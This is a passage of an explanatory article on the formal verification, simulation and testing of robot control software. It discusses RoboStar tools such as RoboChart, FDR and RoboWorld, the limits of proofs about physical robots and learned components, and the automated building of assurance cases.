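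If AI systems write the proofs as well, their mistakes need not be dangerous, because Isabelle's small trusted core checks every step. But the core does not check whether the theorem is the one the engineer needed. An AI system could correctly prove that the handle's limit always lies between 0 and 1, and a reading of exactly 100 would still remove the limit.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026), by Yan, Foster, Cavalcanti and colleagues, automates most of the steps from a written requirement to a verification result. One of its examples is a mail-delivery robot that serves eight offices and must have a probability below 0.5 of running out of battery at each one. The model checker PRISM confirmed this in a model of 643,972 states, taking about 40 seconds for each office. Yet eight probabilities below 0.5 can add up to one, so a robot could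 meet the requirement at every office and still be certain to run out of battery at one of them. The team also checked the average number of moves before the battery ran out against a threshold, but PRISM could not determine whether either threshold was acceptable.

In the same work, the software took less than a second to turn the requirements into formal statements and record the results. Engineers still had to fit each requirement into a template by hand, and the method does not check whether the requirements are adequate. Yan, Foster and colleagues note that earlier attempts to use language models to translate requirements into logic had limited accuracy. Better models may solve that problem and could also suggest properties engineers have overlooked, such as that the handle's limit never falls as the reading rises. Someone who knows what the handle is for would still have to decide which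 suggestions are real requirements.

### Components that learn

That decision is harder for a component that learns from data. An engineer can state in a sentence how a handle should affect a speed limit, but no comparable rule exists for recognising a person in a camera image. Cavalcanti told Scientific Computing World that AI components are "a black box" and that the main challenge is to determine their specifications.

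She responds that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any one component. She says RoboStar can model what an AI component does and use that model to establish properties of the robot. The underwater vehicle suggests how this might work. Its safety monitor can switch to a slower mode when the risk rises and to emergency manoeuvres when a collision threatens. Such a monitor could restrain a vehicle whatever a learned planner recommended, so engineers could concentrate their proofs on the monitor. However, the approach would fail if the monitor relied on another learned component to detect obstacles.

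Cavalcanti accepts that this is a difficulty. "I'm not saying it's a solved problem, not at all," she told Scientific Computing World. She said that claims about the system depend on work on its components, and that the technology for that work is still developing.

Probabilities may help in some cases. Yan, Foster and colleagues suggest that a specification could require a chemical detector to find a dangerous gas with a probability of at least 0.95. PRISM could then calculate how a given detection rate affects the whole robot. But someone has to measure that rate, and the measurement is reliable only if the robot operates in conditions similar to the tests.

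### Robots that change their own behaviour

RoboSAPIENS, a European project led by Peter Gorm Larsen at Aarhus University, studies how robots can adapt safely to unexpected changes. Its plans include using deep learning to estimate and reduce a robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. RoboStar's part is to model and verify the project's software architecture and case studies. Cavalcanti says in Scientific Computing World's *Engineering trustworthy robots* that she aims to automate adaptation so that robots can deal with uncertainty more autonomously.

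In this line of work, the TurtleBot planner is part of a loop that monitors the robot, analyses what has changed, plans a response and carries it out, in this case after an unexpected sensor failure. A maintenance robot that unscrews laptop screens uses a similar loop to adapt to new types of screw. Yan, Foster and colleagues checked that the robot's knowledge store returns a camera image on request, and that the planner can reach its planning step and cannot deadlock or run for ever without a visible event. These checks cover how the loop runs, but they don't show that the robot has identified the screw correctly or that its new plan is a good one.

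The same team proposes that an adaptive robot could rerun its verification before it changes its software, and reject a change that would compromise safety. Proofs that take seconds are especially useful here because the robot has to wait for the result. But Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues note that their method can run without human help only while the invariants remain valid. An old invariant may stop being true in an unprecedented situation.

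Cavalcanti's recent work also extends the properties a robot should satisfy to SLEEC requirements, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) cites several papers she co-wrote on specifying and verifying these requirements. She co-wrote two more papers in 2026, one on making decisions with such requirements in different situations and one on adapting an agent's workflow to norms. RoboStar announced an invited talk by her that May on engineering norm-aware robots that adapt themselves.

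Suppose a care robot has one rule to call for help when a patient falls and another to respect a patient's refusal of help. The rules conflict when a patient falls and refuses help. If engineers write the rules precisely, they can find the conflict before the robot encounters it, decide which rule takes priority, and check the robot's model against the revised rules. This partly addresses Michael Fisher's concern that a reliable robot may still pursue a bad goal. RoboStar's new Manchester team may take this further, because its leader, Louise Dennis, works on machine ethics and on software agents that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

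Learned components remain a problem even with norms. The care robot can respect a refusal only if it recognises one, and it may depend on a learned speech or vision system to do so.

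## Simulation, testing and the gap between model and world

Cavalcanti objects to relying on proof alone because robots wear out and develop faults, and this applies whether or not a robot learns. She told Scientific Computing World that in a laboratory, people also move the reagents and instruments the robot needs. Even when engineers can prove how the software will respond to an event, they cannot prove that a worn sensor will detect it.

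### One design, checked three ways

Li, Ribeiro and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, designed a small exploring robot that avoids obstacles, looks for a charging station and must stop when an operator commands it. Their study, *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart* (2024), shows the different roles of proof, simulation and physical tests.

The team used FDR to check the stop requirement and showed that, in the model, a command always leads to a call to the stop operation, whatever happened before. No number of trial runs could establish this. But the proof covers only the software, and Li and colleagues point out that the deadline applies to the call, not to the time the robot takes to come to rest.

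FDR also found a fault in an earlier version of the design. The robot decides whether it is stuck by comparing two odometer readings, so the team required it to take a reading whenever it met an obstacle. FDR produced a sequence of events in which the robot turned away before taking the reading, so it could have used an old or unset value. Someone watching a simulation might have noticed only that the robot occasionally reversed for no obvious reason.

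The team then ran the generated code in the ARGoS simulator, in an arena 1.5 metres square with randomly placed obstacles and a light to represent the charging station. In one run the robot met an obstacle at time step 10 and was still turning when a command arrived at step 20 and it stopped. In another it avoided the obstacles and reached the light. The four requirements that the team had proved do not include the robot ever finding its charging station, so the simulation tested behaviour that the proofs did not cover.

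Finally, the team used two physical robots: the e-puck, a wheeled robot about seven centimetres across, and the hexaberry, built at York around a Raspberry Pi computer. The e-puck ran the simulation code unmodified, although the team had to adapt some operations and sensor readings to each type of robot. An infrared beacon interfered with the proximity sensors, so the robots began avoiding obstacles that did not exist. The team reduced the problem by synchronising the beacon with the robots' control cycle. It also had to set separate turning times for the simulator and each robot.

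Li and colleagues plot two simulated trials and four physical ones, two on each robot, and call the results "similar", but they give no figure for how closely the runs agree. The plots support the claim that the software goes through the same kinds of behaviour in simulation and on both robots, but they don't show that a robot stops in the distance predicted by its simulation. Li and colleagues consider a few simulated trials sufficient because the behaviour is deterministic. That is reasonable when the software receives the same inputs each time, but the false obstacles show that inputs may vary on a physical robot.

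### Giving the software a body

RoboChart leaves out the robot's wheels and sensors, but RoboSim has a second kind of diagram for them. In the 2021 chapter, Cavalcanti and colleagues build a physical model of the pod from links (rigid parts), joints, sensors and actuators. An H-shaped frame carries four wheels, and motors turn the joints. Differential equations describe how the moving parts and sensors behave over time.

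One of the sensors is the dead man's handle, which the chapter models as a spring. Its input is the force that the driver applies and its output is a voltage. When the driver lets go, the handle returns to its starting position. For an ordinary spring of stiffness K, a steady force F holds the handle at the position

p = F / K

Wear could make the pod faster without any change to the software. A spring that has lost a fifth of its stiffness moves a quarter further under the same force, so if the voltage rises with the handle's position, the same grip would allow a higher speed.

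A platform mapping connects the physical model to the software by defining each event and operation that the software uses in terms of sensors and actuators. For the pod, the handle event is always available and carries the sensor's voltage. The setSpeed operation stands for the equations of a PID controller, a standard device that continually corrects the motors according to the difference between the requested and actual speeds. Without the mapping, a proof that the software calls setSpeed(0) would establish nothing about how the wheels move.

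The pod's physical model omits the vehicle's body and replaces the steering mechanism with a simpler one. Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model would include properties such as weight and shape, which affect how the pod moves.

The treatment of physics also poses a problem for the premise that proof and simulation should share one semantics. Cavalcanti's 2019 slides describe two automatic translations of a physical model. One produces a file for robot simulators, which have their own physics engines, so the model's equations are "(mostly) ignored". The other translates the model into a version of CSP for proof and uses the equations. Relying on existing simulators saves much work, but it means that a simulation and a proof of the same diagram can rest on different physics. A simulator might let a tyre slip on a bend where the equations assume that it grips. The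 shared semantics therefore links simulation and proof more firmly for the control software than for the robot's motion.

### Stating assumptions about the world

A robot's surroundings are harder to describe than the robot itself. Cavalcanti accepts the objection that mathematics cannot capture the physical world, and she developed a reply with Baxter, Carvalho and other colleagues in the 2023 paper *RoboWorld*. They write that modelling the environment is "very challenging, if not impossible", and propose instead recording what has to be true of it. Roboticists often have such conditions in mind, for example about the wind, the layout of rooms or the robot's weight, but they rarely write them down.

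A simulation contains one particular room, with each obstacle in a chosen place, while a RoboWorld document describes every room that meets its conditions. The document is written in restricted English, which RoboTool translates into a mathematical process that leaves unspecified anything the conditions do not determine. If engineers prove a property of the robot together with this process, the property holds in every environment that satisfies the document.

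The 2021 chapter gives an extract for the pod, which states that the arena is two-dimensional, that some locations contain an obstacle, and that "the gradient of the ground is 0". The people responsible for the pod can check the last condition by surveying the route. They can then keep the pod off hills and tell a regulator that the evidence applies only to level ground.

The cost is that a proof that depends on this condition no longer applies once the road slopes. Suppose the pod is travelling at 4 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance for speed v and deceleration a is

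d = v² / 2a

On level ground this gives 4 metres. On a downhill slope of one in twenty, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 metres per second squared, and the pod needs about 5.3 metres. Its software could behave exactly as proved and the pod would still hit something 5 metres away. Engineers could replace the zero gradient with a range of gradients, but they would then have to model how the slope affects the pod's motion.

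The same extract contains a less obvious assumption. It defines setSpeed(x) as an operation after which the robot's speed "is set to x km/h". Read literally, this means that the pod changes speed instantly, which is false even on level ground. RoboWorld makes written assumptions easier to find and discuss, but it cannot supply those that nobody thought to write, and a sentence that looks like a definition can contain an unstated assumption. Cavalcanti's reply to the objection is therefore good but incomplete. Engineers can use it to see where a proof stops applying, but someone still has to find out whether the real site meets the conditions.

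### Tests from faulty designs

RoboStar's tools generate tests from mutants, which are copies of a RoboChart model that each contain a deliberate error. FDR compares each mutant with the original. If a mutant can do something that the original cannot, FDR reports a sequence of events that ends in the wrong behaviour. The tester can then take the real software through the earlier events and check that the last one does not happen.

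Baxter and colleagues applied this to a rescue drone that flies to a target, lands when its camera finds it, delivers supplies and flies back. The mutants produced 21 sequences. In one, the drone takes off, starts to move, finds the target immediately, and two time units later makes the error of taking off again without having landed. But the sequence makes a poor test, because the drone could find its target that soon only if the target were at the starting point.

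The team's RoboWorld document puts the target at least one metre from the start. With this condition, FDR ruled out 13 of the 21 sequences as impossible. To replace them, the method adds each impossible opening to the behaviours the original design allows, so that FDR stops reporting it as an error and looks for another. After three rounds the team had 19 usable tests. One of them checks for the same unwanted take-off but gives the drone one time unit to fly before it finds the target.

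Some of the discarded tests may have been worth keeping. The document links finding the target to the drone's position, which in effect assumes that the camera is never wrong. But the e-puck's sensors detected obstacles that were not there, and a camera could make a similar mistake just after take-off. Testing how the drone responds to a false detection would require one of the sequences that the method removed.

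State explosion is another problem with the method. The team had to divide space and time into discrete steps for FDR, which Baxter and colleagues say "scales poorly for larger environments". In 2023 they were adapting RoboWorld for CORA, a tool that handles continuous movement directly.

Testers cannot simply repeat a simulator test on a real robot. In simulation, they control both the robot and its surroundings and can inspect any variable. On the real machine, according to Cavalcanti and colleagues, they control only the robot's initial state, often cannot control the whole environment, and can observe much less. Adding code to record more can change the program's timing, making it slightly different from the program that will be used.

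They therefore want to convert each simulation test into a deployment test and record the link between the two. Suppose the pod stops within 4 metres in simulation but takes 5.3 metres on the street. If the street test was converted from the simulation test, engineers know that the design worked under the simulated conditions and can look for what differs, such as a slope, a worn brake, an error in the code that drives the motors, or a mistake in the simulator's physics. If the pod fails in simulation too, they should look at the design first.

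Several parts of this plan have advanced since the 2021 chapter. RoboWorld was still under development then, but by 2023 it had a full formal semantics and an editor that helps users write valid sentences. Li and colleagues have since run generated code on physical robots. Test conversion was future work in 2021, and Cavalcanti still described it as an aim in the interview published in February 2025. Its absence is important because converting tests would let engineers trace a difference between simulation and robot back to a particular test.

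### From proof results to an assurance case

The flowchart in Cavalcanti's 2019 slides ends with a robot certified for safe use, but a regulator needs an argument that connects the proofs and test results to the robot's safety. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many safety standards require one, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Engineers commonly draw it as a tree with a claim at the top, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". They divide this claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each hazard, until a piece of evidence can support each one. They also attach the assumptions on which the argument depends, which could include a RoboWorld condition such as level ground.

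The 2026 work on assurance cases by Yan, Foster and colleagues automates the lowest part of the tree. One of their examples is an industrial painting robot that uses high voltage to charge the paint. If the voltage stayed on after the controller's 24-volt supply failed, a spark could ignite paint particles in the air. One software requirement is therefore that the controller set the requested voltage to zero when the supply is off.

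An engineer enters this requirement in a template that reads roughly, "When this event occurs, that event shall also be seen." The tool translates it into CSP, FDR checks it against the RoboChart model, and the result becomes evidence for a claim that model checking has verified the requirement. That claim supports the higher-level claim that the software implements the requirement. The tool records failures as well as successes. When engineers change the design and repeat the check, the new result replaces the old one, so the argument does not rest on a proof about an outdated model.

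Yan, Foster and colleagues estimate that filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, while writing the formal statement by hand would take 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case another one or two. These estimates suggest that the first use saves little time, though they call the time saved substantial. The larger benefits are that engineers need not know CSP and can repeat the whole process with little effort after each change.

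The English template also implies more than the check shows. FDR compares only traces here, so a controller that received the power-off signal and then did nothing would pass, like the robot that stopped for good at its first obstacle. A deadlock check would not be enough in this case, because the specification lets the controller go on accepting power-off signals for ever. Yan, Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related template does not force the required event to happen, and they plan to add stronger forms of refinement. Until they do, a reader of the assurance case could easily think the evidence shows that the voltage request will fall to zero.

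Cavalcanti calls for proof, simulation and testing together in her fourth premise, but this method so far covers only proof. Yan, Foster and colleagues leave evidence from the other two to future work, and engineers still have to add Isabelle's results to the case by hand. The four examples are small, and the team says they do not represent industrial-scale applications.

The method assumes that an engineer will review the finished case before submitting it to a certification authority. Yan, Foster and colleagues do not report that any authority has received or accepted one of their four cases, so it is unknown whether a regulator would accept this kind of evidence for a robot. A regulator assessing the painting robot would also need evidence about equipment outside the RoboChart model, including whether the high voltage falls when the software requests zero.
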